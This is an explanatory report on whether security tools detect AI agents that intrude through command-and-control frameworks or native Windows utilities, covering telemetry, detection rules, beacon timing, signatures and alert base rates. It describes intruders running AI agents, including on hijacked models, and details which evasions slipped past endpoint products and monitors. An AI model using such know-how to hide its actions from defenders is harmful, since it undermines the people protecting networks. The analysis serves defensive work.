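# How detectable AI agents are when they intrude with command-and-control frameworks or with a system's own tools

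## What security tools see when an AI agent acts on a network

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out actions through tools. The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, runs the action it specifies and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. Companies use such agents to probe their own networks for weaknesses, and intruders use them too. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts saw several groups run open-source agents during live intrusions.

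An AI agent that has broken into a machine can work through a command-and-control (C2) framework, a toolkit for directing compromised machines through software that the intruder installs on them. It can also use the machine's own shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the utilities that came with the operating system. The agent may reach the same goal either way, but the defender sees different evidence. A framework puts a foreign program on the machine and usually sends regular traffic to an outside server, whereas the shell and utilities are already there and administrators use them every day.

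It is unclear whether that makes the shell harder to detect, partly because people use "detected" for several different events.

### From the model to the analyst

Listing the user accounts on a Windows machine is a useful example to follow because it damages nothing and intruders do it routinely. The list helps them decide what to do next. The technique has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and much of the security industry uses as a common vocabulary. MITRE's *Account Discovery* (2020) numbers the technique T1087.001, classifies it under "Discovery", and lists dozens of hacking groups and malicious programs that have used it, including Stuxnet.

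Suppose the agent already has a shell on the machine. The model outputs a command to list the local accounts. The harness passes the command to the shell, which starts Net, a native utility (a program supplied with the operating system) that MITRE (2017) describes as a command-line tool for controlling users, groups, services and network connections. Net prints the accounts, and the harness adds them to the model's input for the next step.

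The defender's evidence begins when Windows starts the new process, and it includes none of the model's reasoning. Sysmon, a logging component built into Windows, can record this event. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* lists the record's contents: the time, the full command line, the parent process that launched the program, cryptographic hashes that identify the program file, and a unique identifier that ties the process to later events. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products gather similar records of a computer's activity with their own sensors. They also raise alerts and can block programs or isolate the machine. All these records, along with those of files, logins and connections, are called telemetry. Some telemetry exists only if someone has turned on the logging. For example, Windows has its own process-creation event, which can include the command line, and MITRE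 lists it among the kinds of logging that administrators should enable.

A process record is a single event, and Microsoft notes that "No single event indicates malicious activity by itself." An alert is a notice that some telemetry has matched a detection rule or model, so somebody has to write a rule before the record can trigger one. *Local Accounts Discovery* (Zinniatullin and Yugoslavskiy, 2019) is a rule for this action, written in Sigma, an open format that defenders can convert for their own products. It matches process-creation records in which the program is Net and the command line refers to users, unless the command line also contains options for adding, deleting or changing an account, or for querying the wider network. Other branches of the rule cover other Windows utilities that give similar information. The rule includes the ATT&CK number, so an analyst who receives the alert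 can look up what it might mean. Its severity is "low", and its false-positives field lists administrators or users who list accounts for a legitimate reason.

An analyst who opens such an alert has to look at what surrounds the command. MITRE's *Enumeration of User or Account Information Across Platforms* (2025) suggests concentrating on users who are not administrators and on short bursts of listing commands, which may indicate automation. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of User Discovery via Local and Remote Enumeration* (2025) advises checking the parent process to see whether the listing came from a system service or from a shell that nobody was typing into. An agent's harness will often fit both descriptions, but so will an IT department's routine inventory script. The process record for one command looks the same whether a person, a script or a language model composed it, so an agent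 can be distinguished, if at all, only by the pace and order of many commands.

### Implant, controller and channel

The agent can also list the same accounts through a C2 framework. The framework has a controller, which is a server that the intruder runs; an implant, which is the program on the compromised machine; and a channel that carries instructions to the implant and results back. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for penetration testers (people whom an organisation hires to attack it) that criminals and state groups also use. *Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) describes Cobalt Strike's architecture as a server, an implant on each compromised system, and a client through which the operator controls the server. When an agent is the operator, the harness replaces the person at the client.

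At an interval the operator chooses, the implant contacts the server, identifies itself and checks for commands. The server replies with commands, or with a stock response if there are none. The implant runs the commands and sends the output back in a separate request, labelled so that the server can tell which implant sent it. The server may then send a closing reply. The agent's request to list accounts therefore waits at the server until the implant next checks in. Defenders call this recurring contact a beacon, while Cobalt Strike's makers use "Beacon" for the implant itself. Cobalt Strike's implants can also relay through one another, a feature meant to limit how many compromised machines contact the outside server.

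Besides the process record, a defender can examine the implant's code, which may match a known signature, and its beacon, whose timing and size may stand out even if the traffic is encrypted.

Whether the listing itself leaves a process record depends on how the implant does it. According to the ATT&CK entry on local accounts, Empire, another C2 framework, can collect account information itself; Pony, a password stealer, calls a Windows function directly; and Elise, a backdoor, runs Net after contacting its server. A direct function call need not start a new process, and without one the Sigma rule has nothing to match. MITRE's guidance therefore covers calls to system functions as well as commands, and its log sources include the Windows security events that record the listing of groups.

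### Living off the land still needs a channel

Intruding with tools already on the system is called living off the land. CISA (2024), the US cyber-defence agency, writing with the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies in four other countries, says this appeals to intruders because the tools are already in place, the organisation trusts them, and the intruder doesn't have to build anything. CISA describes intruders using third-party remote administration and security software in a similar way. Organisations install such software to run commands on every machine, including the servers that control everyone's accounts, so an intruder who hijacks it can do the same.

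A single intrusion can use a C2 framework and also live off the land by running the system's own tools. Brute Ratel C4, for example, is a C2 framework that can run the native Net utility, according to MITRE's *Account Discovery* entry for network-wide accounts. A defender may then find both an ordinary-looking process record and the implant behind it, and the parent process can connect the two.

An intruder who uses no implant or C2 framework still needs command and control, because instructions have to get in and results have to get out. ATT&CK's definition of command and control covers any technique for communicating with compromised systems, and the techniques MITRE lists there include ordinary web services, remote desktop software, developers' remote-access features and the response functions of EDR products. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and types into the shell, the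 channel is the login session, which can leave a login record and a connection. When comparing two agents, it helps to ask separately which program performed the action and what carried the instruction to it. An evaluation that replaces the framework with the shell, and also a beacon with a remote login, changes both the program and the channel.

### Where the agent itself runs

With an AI agent there is a further connection to account for, the one between the harness and the model.

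Often the harness runs outside the victim's network, on a machine that the intruder controls. Help Net Security reported that Google's analysts found such a setup on an exposed server, which held data stolen from victims and a framework named exploit_agent that was linked to several commercial and locally run language models. Because the calls to the model never cross the victim's network, the defender can see attempts to break in, the command-and-control channel and what the commands do on each machine, but no traffic that points to a language model. The defender therefore has to infer from behaviour that an agent is at work.

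"Outside" can also mean outside the target machines but on the same network. Prinos and Brush (*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, 2026) tested Microsoft's Defender XDR against NodeZero, an autonomous penetration tester that their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells. They ran NodeZero from a separate machine on the same virtual network as its eight targets. An attacker in that position produces logins and connections between neighbouring machines, which a monitor at the network's edge could miss entirely.

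The harness can instead run on the compromised machine and call its model over the internet. The model then supplies the commands, so the harness needs no stream of them from an intruder, and its traffic goes to the model's provider instead of a controller. The defender can look for a new process on the machine and for outbound connections from it, roughly one for each step the model plans. Detecting the connections takes some preparation, because Sysmon doesn't record network connections by default. Microsoft says this is because there are so many of them. Sysmon's records of domain-name lookups can still give an early indication, even when the traffic is encrypted.

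Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, treat this dependence on a remote model as a weakness for the attacker. Their example is a demonstration program by HYAS Labs that recorded keystrokes and had ChatGPT write parts of its code while it ran. They point out that a network intrusion detection system or a simple block list of addresses could have stopped it. However, the usefulness of these defenses depends on the machine, because sudden contact with a model provider is odd for a database server but not for a laptop in an office where everyone uses that provider. A list of well-known providers may also be incomplete, because the agent can use somebody else's model. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reported on an agent that runs on hijacked models.

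An attacker's program can avoid calling a remote model if the victim's machine already hosts a language model. Oesch and colleagues built a small demonstration that finds such a model and uses it to write the functions of a malicious script. They recommend that defenders log the inputs and outputs of local models and raise alerts on unusual requests for code. The program falls short of an agent as defined here, because the researchers fixed its plan in advance and the model only filled in the functions. It also works only on machines that already have a suitable model installed.

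### Four meanings of "detected"

A claim that a defender detected or missed an agent may refer to whether the defender recorded the agent's action, raised an alert about it, investigated it or contained it.

An action is recorded if telemetry of it exists somewhere, but this does not always happen. CISA warns that default logging settings do not capture everything. Prinos and Brush cite a test of eleven commercial EDR products against four attack scenarios. Most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

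A security tool raises an alert only if it has an enabled rule that covers the action. Splunk's *Detection* page describes a rule that detects when someone lists local accounts through a different Windows utility, but the rule is disabled by default. Once enabled, it runs hourly, so an alert can come almost an hour after the action even when everything works. Prinos and Brush also cite a study that found that three vendors' rule sets covered only about 48% to 55% of ATT&CK techniques. The study also found that having a rule for a technique does not guarantee that the product will catch a real attack that uses it.

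Investigation means that a person, or increasingly a program, has examined the alert and worked out what caused it. The number of alerts makes this difficult. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres that counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to thirteen, belonged to true attacks. CISA notes that an investigation in a large organisation may take several months, while the intruder continues to expand their access.

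Containment stops an intruder from going further, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account, and can happen without waiting for an analyst. In early trials by Prinos and Brush, Defender's automatic response locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions, and several test runs in a row produced almost no results.

The four outcomes therefore do not always arrive in order, and the same action can be treated very differently depending on what happens around it. With process logging on and the Sigma rule loaded, the account listing immediately produces a record and a low-severity alert that may sit unread. If the agent then tries to steal a password and the EDR product isolates the machine, the listing becomes part of a contained intrusion even though nobody looked at it. Time to detection, which runs from the agent's first action to the first alert or response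 attributable to it, depends on whether the unread alert counts. So does stealth, the chance that an agent reaches its objective undetected. A stealth figure means little unless the evaluator states which defence the agent faced and which of the four outcomes counted as detection.

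## How defenders recognise command-and-control frameworks

Defenders can study a C2 framework before they encounter it in an intrusion. They can run Cobalt Strike in a laboratory, record its files, code in memory and traffic, and then search their own network for anything similar. An agent that types commands into a shell gives them no such framework to study. This preparation helps more when defenders search for traits of the implant that take an intruder a lot of work to change, because an intruder can change others in seconds.

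### Signatures in files and in memory

The simplest check compares a file on the machine with a list of known malicious files. Security tools do this using a hash, a short value computed from a file's entire contents. Two different files almost never share a hash, so a match is close to proof. However, as the security researcher David Bianco pointed out in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash.

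Looser signatures can still match a file after small changes. Similar files have similar "fuzzy" hashes, and a rule in YARA, a common format for describing malicious files, can match code shared by many versions of a tool. Both methods need recognisable bytes in the file, and an encrypted implant has none on disk. A file scan can then assess only the wrapper around the encrypted code. Karantzas and Patsakis (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, tried to start Cobalt Strike implants on machines running commercial endpoint products. SentinelOne's product flagged one file because it was unsigned and its contents looked random, as encrypted data does.

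An encrypted implant must be decrypted before it can run, which exposes its code in the machine's memory. A scanner can then compare that code with signatures of known frameworks. In the same tests, Kaspersky's product blocked code in memory and gave it a name that included "Cobalt". ESET's product also found malicious code in memory but misidentified it as Meterpreter, the implant of a different framework. It still blocked the attack, but the wrong name could mislead whoever investigates afterwards.

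Scanning all memory all the time would take a lot of computing power, so products tend to wait for a suspicious event. Karantzas and Patsakis report that CrowdStrike's product examines memory after a program calls certain Windows functions that reserve it. An implant may escape if it starts without triggering the scan, or if the intruder has altered its code enough to avoid being recognised. Scanners can also malfunction. Three of the four attacks on Cynet's product succeeded without an alert, and the company blamed a fault in its memory scanner, which it then fixed.

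### Fingerprints of network traffic

Defenders can check the contents of network traffic against rules for known malicious tools. These rules often match a trait that harmless software shares. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a rule that raises an alert on every web request with a particular User-Agent, the text a program sends to identify itself to a web server. A single harmless application with the same User-Agent can flood analysts with alerts. A narrower rule, tied more closely to what the malware does, would cause fewer false alarms but miss more variants.

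Encryption hides the contents of a connection but leaves part of the opening handshake readable. The tools JA3 and JA4 turn the handshake into a fingerprint, which defenders can compare with those of known malware. The fingerprint identifies the software that made the connection, which harmless programs may also use. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, fingerprinted a Python program that imitated an AI agent's traffic. The fingerprint showed that the client was a program rather than a browser, but did not appear in a public list of malicious fingerprints.

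The sizes and directions of messages also remain visible. Cobalt Strike's operators can make its traffic imitate a popular website, so Parssegny and colleagues trained a separate model for each imitated site. When a connection appears to go to Amazon, for instance, their method compares it with real Amazon traffic and with Cobalt Strike's imitation of it. The two most useful differences were that an implant sends a message of the same small size each time it checks in and finds no commands, and that an implant stealing data sends more than it receives, whereas a web browser mostly receives.

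The models' average F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of malicious connections found), ranged from 0.78 to a perfect 1. On recordings of real attacks from 2023, the method scored 0.99 where its training data included the intruder's configuration, and did worse on four recordings where it didn't. So the method recognises particular configurations of Cobalt Strike more reliably than Cobalt Strike in general.

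Parssegny and colleagues also found that their models could identify malicious traffic by the machines and networks it came from. The malicious traffic came from Windows machines in a virtual laboratory, while the ordinary traffic came from Linux machines and real servers. The researchers had to remove connection times and certain packet markings because these revealed the source of the traffic. Anyone who measures detection on a test network can run into the same problem.

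Learning configurations is still worthwhile if intruders reuse them. The security company NCC Group collected more than 120,000 Cobalt Strike implants from the internet between 2018 and 2022. Parssegny and colleagues counted 827 instances that imitated the website of the restaurant chain Smashburger, with only three configurations among them. They also counted 4,949 instances that imitated jQuery, a code library that many websites load, with 601 configurations. These counts overstate the number of servers, because each server counted once for every month it stayed online. They also end in 2022 and cover only Cobalt Strike, so they can't show how common Cobalt Strike is today or how many intruders have moved to open-source alternatives such as Sliver.

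### The timing of the beacon

To look for a beacon, the defender takes the contacts between one machine and one outside address and calculates the gap between each contact and the next. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) treats a low standard deviation of these gaps as a sign of a beacon. A deviation of three seconds is tiny if the gaps last an hour and large if they last five seconds, so it helps to divide by the average gap. The result is the coefficient of variation (CV):

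CV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

If an implant makes contact every 60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05. Most frameworks can randomise the gaps between contacts. If the gaps are spread evenly between 48 and 72 seconds, their standard deviation is the width of that range divided by √12, or 24 ÷ 3.46 = 6.9 seconds, and the CV is 6.9 ÷ 60, or about 0.12. The traffic is still very regular, even though the gaps vary by up to 20% either way. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) therefore advises defenders to analyse the whole distribution of gaps instead of expecting a fixed period.

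Missing log entries can obscure an implant's regular timing more than randomisation does. If an implant makes contact exactly every 60 seconds but the log misses one contact in ten at random, some intervals appear to last 120 seconds or more, and the coefficient of variation rises from 0 to about 0.32. *MORTON* (2020), which detects regular contacts in records of domain-name lookups, therefore scores detection methods on how well they handle missing entries. Methods based on the median are less affected, because nine in ten of the recorded intervals are still 60 seconds long.

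Few measured values are available for comparison. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), an unreviewed single-author report, gives a CV of 0.31 for a small malware program that had learned when to act and 9.79 for a harmless process. The program was not a language model, and Luo timed events on the machine instead of connections to a server. Sohail generated artificial human browsing from a distribution whose CV is exactly 1, so that figure reflects an assumption about how people browse. The table lists these values in order, along with one for Sohail's simulated agent.

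| Activity | CV of the gaps | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contact every 60 seconds, standard deviation 3 | 0.05 | calculated |
| Gaps spread evenly from 48 to 72 seconds | 0.12 | calculated |
| Malware program with learned timing | 0.31 | measured by Luo |
| Exact 60-second beacon, one contact in ten missing from the log | 0.32 | calculated |
| Simulated agent that pauses to think | 0.53 | calculated from the distribution Sohail assumed |
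| Simulated human browsing | 1.0 | calculated from the distribution Sohail assumed |
| One harmless process | 9.79 | measured by Luo |

Legitimate software that polls on a schedule would rank at the top of the table. A monitoring program that reports to its server every minute can easily have a CV of 0.05, so timing alone can't distinguish it from an implant. Luo used an automated defender that killed suspicious processes, and after the first round of experiments required it to check where a process came from before killing it, because the system's own heartbeats were regular too. When Luo tested the detector on 15 harmless processes, its one false alarm was a scripted administrator's shell. Organisations can exempt the polling software they know about, but they must keep the list current, and an intruder who hijacks a management tool may benefit from the exemption.

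Defenders can also examine how long the gaps between messages last, not just how regular they are. *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* (2025) measured the idle time between messages that carried data. In 92% of cases, it was at most 28 seconds for the malware of advanced hacking groups, 84 seconds for botnets and 184 seconds for legitimate traffic. The advanced malware sent data in bursts and then paused, a pattern that averaging the gaps would hide.

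### Whether an agent's pauses look like a beacon

If an agent works through a C2 framework, the implant checks in on its own timer regardless of what the model is doing, so the beacon looks the same as it would with a human operator. The agent may still affect the timing indirectly, because commands wait for the next check-in. With a check-in every 60 seconds, each command waits 30 seconds on average. An intruder who wants the agent to work faster has to shorten the interval, which gives the defender more contacts to analyse.

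If the harness runs on the compromised machine instead, the gap between its outbound connections is roughly the time the model takes to plan plus the time the previous action takes to run. Sohail tested something close to this. The study imitated agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call remote tools, and drew the pauses between calls from a distribution meant to represent a model's thinking time. It also included simulated human browsing, ordinary automation and C2 traffic. Each of the eleven traffic patterns ran for 60 seconds, five times, under three levels of encryption and inspection. Sohail then scored them with RITA, an open-source program that rates the regularity of connections from 0 to 1.

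Every pattern scored 0, including the C2 traffic that RITA is supposed to catch. Sohail attributes the C2 result to a shortage of data, as each run left fewer than 12 connection records, too few for RITA to calculate a score. For the agents, Sohail concludes that RITA has a real blind spot, because a model's pauses are too varied and too skewed towards long delays. The evidence for this is weak, since the test also failed to detect the C2 beacons planted in it. The same shortage of data could explain the simulated single agent's score, because it paused for about five seconds on average and would make only about a dozen calls in a one-minute run. Its pauses would also be only slightly skewed, at about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1 by the standard formula for the skewness measure that RITA uses.

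Nobody appears to have published the timing of a live agent's traffic during an intrusion. The 0.53 in the table suggests that an agent's pauses would be less regular than those of a typical beacon and more regular than those in a person's browsing. Real pauses may vary more, since one command can finish instantly and the next take minutes.

An organisation that decrypts and inspects its traffic has better evidence than timing. Inspection let Sohail read the names of the tools the simulated agents called and the terminal commands and database queries they sent. Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program, had 44,236 rules loaded but raised no useful alert on this traffic. None of the rules covered the protocol, though defenders could write ones that do.

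### The behaviour of the implant's process

Endpoint products also compare a process's behaviour with what is normal for that kind of process. They check which program started it, where its file is stored, whether it writes code into another process and whether it needs to contact the internet. This can catch an implant that no signature covers. When Karantzas and Patsakis tested Palo Alto's product, the product's cloud service classified one of their files as harmless, but the product blocked the file when it ran because it was inserting code into another process.

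Malicious activity is harder to recognise inside a process that defenders expect to see. The most successful of the four attacks made a legitimate copy of Microsoft Teams load a malicious library, so the implant ran inside a program that normally contacts the internet. Carbon Black Response, a product designed for recording and investigation, logged the activity and the connection to the researchers' server but raised no alert. *After the Breach* (2024) similarly notes that a small change to an attack can often get an intruder past rules that match process, file and network events.

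Some products also stop an attack without recognising it. McAfee's product blocked one file because its policy banned every file of that type, and Minerva's did the same with another. Blocking files this way is good protection, but it isn't evidence that either product can detect Cobalt Strike.

### How often endpoint products caught a known framework

Karantzas and Patsakis provide the most detailed public test of how reliably security products catch a framework as well known as Cobalt Strike, although it is now dated. Prinos and Brush cite the trial as covering eleven products, but a fuller version reports 112 attacks, which works out at four against each of 28 products. All four attacks tried to start a Cobalt Strike implant. The researchers gave this known framework an unfamiliar form by customising its traffic and putting it in purpose-built loaders, and they tried to keep any alerts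 at low severity.

More than half of the attacks succeeded, and most of the successful ones raised no alert. CrowdStrike's product missed three of the four attacks entirely, while Fortinet's blocked all four. F-Secure's EDR product detected three and blocked none. One of its alerts arrived five hours after the attack, but the delay fell to 25 minutes after the company corrected a configuration error. An evaluation that stopped after an hour would have counted that attack as missed before the correction and detected after it.

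The repeat tests are more informative than the totals. SentinelOne's original version raised no alert for three of the attacks. The company then enabled features that looked for the core of the implant instead of the loader around it, and the product blocked all three. Microsoft's Defender missed the Teams attack at first. After an update, it blocked that attack and two others, and detected the fourth without blocking it. The researchers then changed the attacks' recognisable details but kept the same techniques. Defender still blocked two attacks immediately and stopped a third after about 15 minutes, but it missed the malicious-library attack, which now used a different application.

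Detection therefore depends on how much the intruder has changed the framework and on whether the defender's product is current and working, so the framework's name isn't enough to predict the result. The trial tested only whether an implant could start, not whether it could operate unnoticed for a week, and it left out firewalls and other network defences that might have caught the traffic. It also didn't count false alarms, so a product that blocked everything would have looked perfect.

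Newer evidence covers more products but is less specific to C2 frameworks. Prinos and Brush summarise an analysis by Shen and colleagues of about 16,400 detection results from MITRE's evaluations of 37 vendors. It found that endpoint products tend to split a multi-step attack into separate alerts, each too uncertain for the product to act on. *BypassGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts a malicious program as successful if the endpoint product doesn't block or stop it, even if the product raises an alert, so its scores don't measure how often defenders would have noticed the program.

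### What an intruder can replace cheaply

Bianco's Pyramid of Pain ranks evidence by how much trouble defenders cause an intruder by acting on it. File hashes are at the bottom, followed by network addresses and then domain names, which take slightly more effort to change because the intruder has to register, pay for and host new ones. The next level is traces that a tool leaves on machines and networks, such as an unusual User-Agent. The tools themselves come next, and the top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the intruder's ways of working, such as stealing stored passwords and reusing them on other machines.

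Bianco wrote the post after the security company Mandiant published a report on a Chinese hacking group in 2013. Defenders rushed to load the report's list of domains into their security products, but he saw little discussion of its much richer description of how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. A practical reason was that defenders can collect and apply hashes and addresses easily, but not techniques. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* makes this difference part of the ranking.

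Language models make code easier to produce, which affects the levels of the pyramid differently. At the bottom, this changes little for a single intruder, because altering a hash already took almost no effort, but it increases the number of variants. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a director at the software company Cribl, argues that a malicious file may now go out of use before defenders have identified it and shared its hash. Code generation helps less with addresses and domains, since the intruder still has to rent or steal them, though an agent could do the paperwork.

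AI is likely to change the middle levels of Bianco's pyramid the most. Bianco valued detecting traces because it made intruders work out what had given them away and fix it. He valued detecting tools even more, because intruders then had to find or write a replacement and learn to use it. A model can shorten all of this work, and an agent may need no training on a tool that it wrote itself. However, a new tool may be less reliable than a mature framework, and it still has to start a process, occupy memory and communicate with someone, so products that monitor behaviour can still catch it.

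Code generation helps intruders least at the top of Bianco's pyramid. An intruder who wants to steal data from a network has to find out what is there, gain access to it and move it out, regardless of who or what wrote the tools. The TechRadar article concludes that defenders should look for sequences of such steps and how quickly they follow one another. Its author also promotes a detection method built on that idea, but the reasoning follows directly from Bianco's. However, administrators also list accounts and log in to other machines, so this behaviour is the easiest evidence to mistake for ordinary work, even though it is the hardest for an intruder to change.

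## Why native utilities are harder to tell from ordinary work

When an agent uses a utility that came with Windows, the checks that catch a framework find nothing wrong. The file's hash matches the one Microsoft published, its digital signature is valid, and the same program runs on every other Windows machine in the organisation. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), where LOTL stands for "living off the land", says these trusted attributes can mislead defenders into thinking a utility is safe for all users. A detector has to judge how the program is being used, and nearly everyone who uses it is doing ordinary work.

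### Judging the use instead of the program

The most direct evidence is the command's arguments, the text after the program's name that specifies what it should do. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a rule from the EDR product Carbon Black for a Windows utility that manages event logs. The rule matches only if the arguments are for clearing a log, and it exempts ordinary software that does the same. Oesch and colleagues list other warning signs, such as unusual syntax or encoded text that hides what a command does. But most utilities accept the same instruction in several forms, and CISA reports that state-sponsored intruders use the less common ones, which a rule written for only the common form will miss.

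A rule can also check the parent process. Virkud and colleagues describe a Splunk rule that raises an alert when PowerShell, the Windows scripting shell, starts under any of five system processes that intruders often use to move between machines. Splunk tags the rule with six ATT&CK techniques, so the analyst learns that PowerShell started under a suspicious parent process but not why. IT staff who manage machines remotely can trigger the rule too.

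Whether a command looks suspicious depends on the account, the machine and the hour. It is unusual for a payroll clerk to list the network's administrators or for a database server to start a shell. But an intruder with a stolen administrator password is using an account that normally runs such commands, and many legitimate jobs run at night. CISA notes that vulnerability scanners and automated management accounts often perform highly privileged, possibly suspicious actions, which overwhelm analysts unless someone has labelled them as expected.

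The order of events can be stronger evidence than any of these. Listing accounts means little by itself, but it is much harder to explain innocently if the same user then reads stored passwords and, four minutes later, logs in to a server they have never used. To catch this sequence, a detector has to join process records from one machine with login records from another and limit the time allowed between steps. A short limit misses intruders who wait longer, and a long one joins unrelated events. There may also be few steps to join. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for investigating alerts, includes an analysis of 596 randomly chosen alerts. Most of the attack chains behind them covered only two to four of ATT&CK's tactics (the broad stages of an intrusion), although some covered seven.

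### Logging and baselines

All of this depends on records that many organisations don't keep. CISA recommends detailed logging, with copies in a separate central store that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes, so that an intruder who controls a machine can't erase the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led further logging guidance, co-published by CISA in August 2024, that also addresses living off the land. Its four priorities are an approved logging policy, central access to logs so that defenders can correlate them, secure storage, and a strategy for detecting the threats the organisation expects.

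Logs record what happened, but a detector also needs a baseline, a record of what normally happens. CISA advises defenders to keep baselines of network, user, administrative and application activity, and to have software continually compare new activity with them. The agency's red teams, which attack organisations to test them, often found no baseline, and defenders rarely detected the teams' use of native tools. One cause was that security staff worked apart from the IT staff, who knew which scripts were supposed to run.

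A baseline of normal activity takes time to build. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft recommends that organisations start each new Defender policy in audit mode, which records violations without blocking them. It advises them to monitor false positives for 30 days and add exceptions for their own applications before turning on blocking. If an intruder is already inside, the intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline. The baseline also goes out of date whenever staff adopt a new kind of tool.

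### Why an accurate rule still gives mostly false alerts

Suppose an organisation's machines record 1,000,000 uses of native utilities a day and 20 of them are malicious. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 0.002%. A rule catches 90% of the malicious uses and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate ones:

True alerts = 0.9 × 20 = 18

False alerts = 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000

Precision = 18 ÷ (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

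A signature for a known framework might catch only 70% of 20 malicious events but match just one in a million harmless ones. It would raise 14 true alerts and one false one, a precision of about 93%. The signature misses more malicious events than the behavioural rule does, but an analyst can act on almost every alert it raises.

These numbers are illustrative, but the result depends mainly on how the false-positive rate compares with the base rate. Even if the behavioural rule caught every malicious use, its precision would be only about 2%. For half of its alerts to be right, it could flag at most about 18 legitimate uses in a million, 55 times fewer than before. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits this argument to the researcher Axelsson and treats later work on excessive alerts as a response to it.

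False alerts take a lot of time to investigate. In *SherAgent*'s user study, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that pace, the rule's 1,018 alerts would take 170 to 340 hours, or a full working day for 21 to 42 analysts. The signature's 15 alerts would take one analyst 2.5 to 5 hours. In practice, an organisation would give the behavioural rule a low severity, and analysts would leave many of its alerts unread.

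### Combining weak signals

Precision improves a great deal if the defender requires two signals together. Suppose a second rule is as good as the first and the two are independent, meaning that among malicious uses, and among legitimate ones, a match on one rule doesn't change the chance of a match on the other. Both rules then match 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of malicious uses, or 16.2 of the 20, but only 0.001 × 0.001 of legitimate uses, or one in a million. Precision rises to about 94%, slightly better than the signature's.

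Real signals are rarely independent, because one innocent cause can set off several of them. An administrator who repairs servers at two in the morning uses a privileged account, starts shells remotely and logs in to many machines in quick succession. A rule about unusual hours and a rule about the parent process will both flag this person. The table shows how precision changes if the second rule also matches some of the first rule's false alerts.

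| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behavioural rule | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Framework signature | 14 | 1 | 93% |
| Two behavioural rules, independent | 16.2 | 1 | 94% |
| Two rules, second matches 10% of the first's false alerts | 16.2 | 100 | 14% |
| Two rules, second matches 50% of the first's false alerts | 16.2 | 500 | 3% |

For at least half of the alerts to be correct, the second rule can match no more than about 16 of the first rule's 1,000 false alerts. Defenders therefore gain more from a different kind of signal, such as a login record or the reputation of an outside address, than from another rule about the same process.

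Grouping alerts by machine can also help, since the 20 malicious uses may all belong to one intruder, whom the defender has to find only once. If the 1,000 false alerts were spread randomly across 10,000 machines, each machine would have one about every ten days, and a machine with 18 in a day would be obvious. But false alerts also tend to cluster on particular machines. If they all came from 50 administrators' machines, each of those would have 20 a day, and the intruder's machine would not stand out from them.

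Roelofs et al. (2024) trained a model to combine weak signals in the alerts of a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model found 592 attacks with only two false positives. This result comes from one company, and combining alerts can't reveal an attack that raised none. Simpler ways of ranking alerts have more trouble with native tools. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that ranking events by rarity works poorly against living off the land because the intruder's commands are statistically similar to ordinary ones.

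### What fills a real alert queue

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied about 115.6 million alerts that network monitoring raised between April 2018 and July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an Illinois research centre with a nine-person security team. The monitoring raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them were tied to true attacks, meaning those that compromised a system or caused damage. From 2020, a router handled some of the alerts automatically.

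Most of the other alerts described real events. At least 27% concerned real attacks that failed, and 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched an event but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. An administrator's use of a native utility falls into this group. The rule already identifies the event correctly, so making it more accurate won't remove the alert, and the defender has to know why the event happened.

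The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not attacks. It comes to roughly 12,000 alerts, while the centre recorded 11 successful attacks in the period. In one of these, an intruder broke into a database server in November 2021 and used it to scan and attack other machines, setting off about 1,100 alerts. A noisy intruder can therefore produce a large part of the true alerts, while a quiet one produces none. The network alerts could not have detected four of the 11 attacks.

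These figures support the general point about base rates, but they don't give a false-alert rate for native utilities. The centre ran partly open networks that researchers anywhere could reach, and its network monitor didn't capture the process records where most use of native utilities appears. Yang and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to EDR.

Defenders under this kind of pressure often narrow the rule by adding exclusions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes this from triage, which sorts alerts without changing the rule, and finds that exclusions build up and tend to stay in place. CISA's red teams report that defenders make overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running programs on other machines, because administrators use it regularly. Intruders often use these exceptions to move through a network undetected.

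### What the rules leave out

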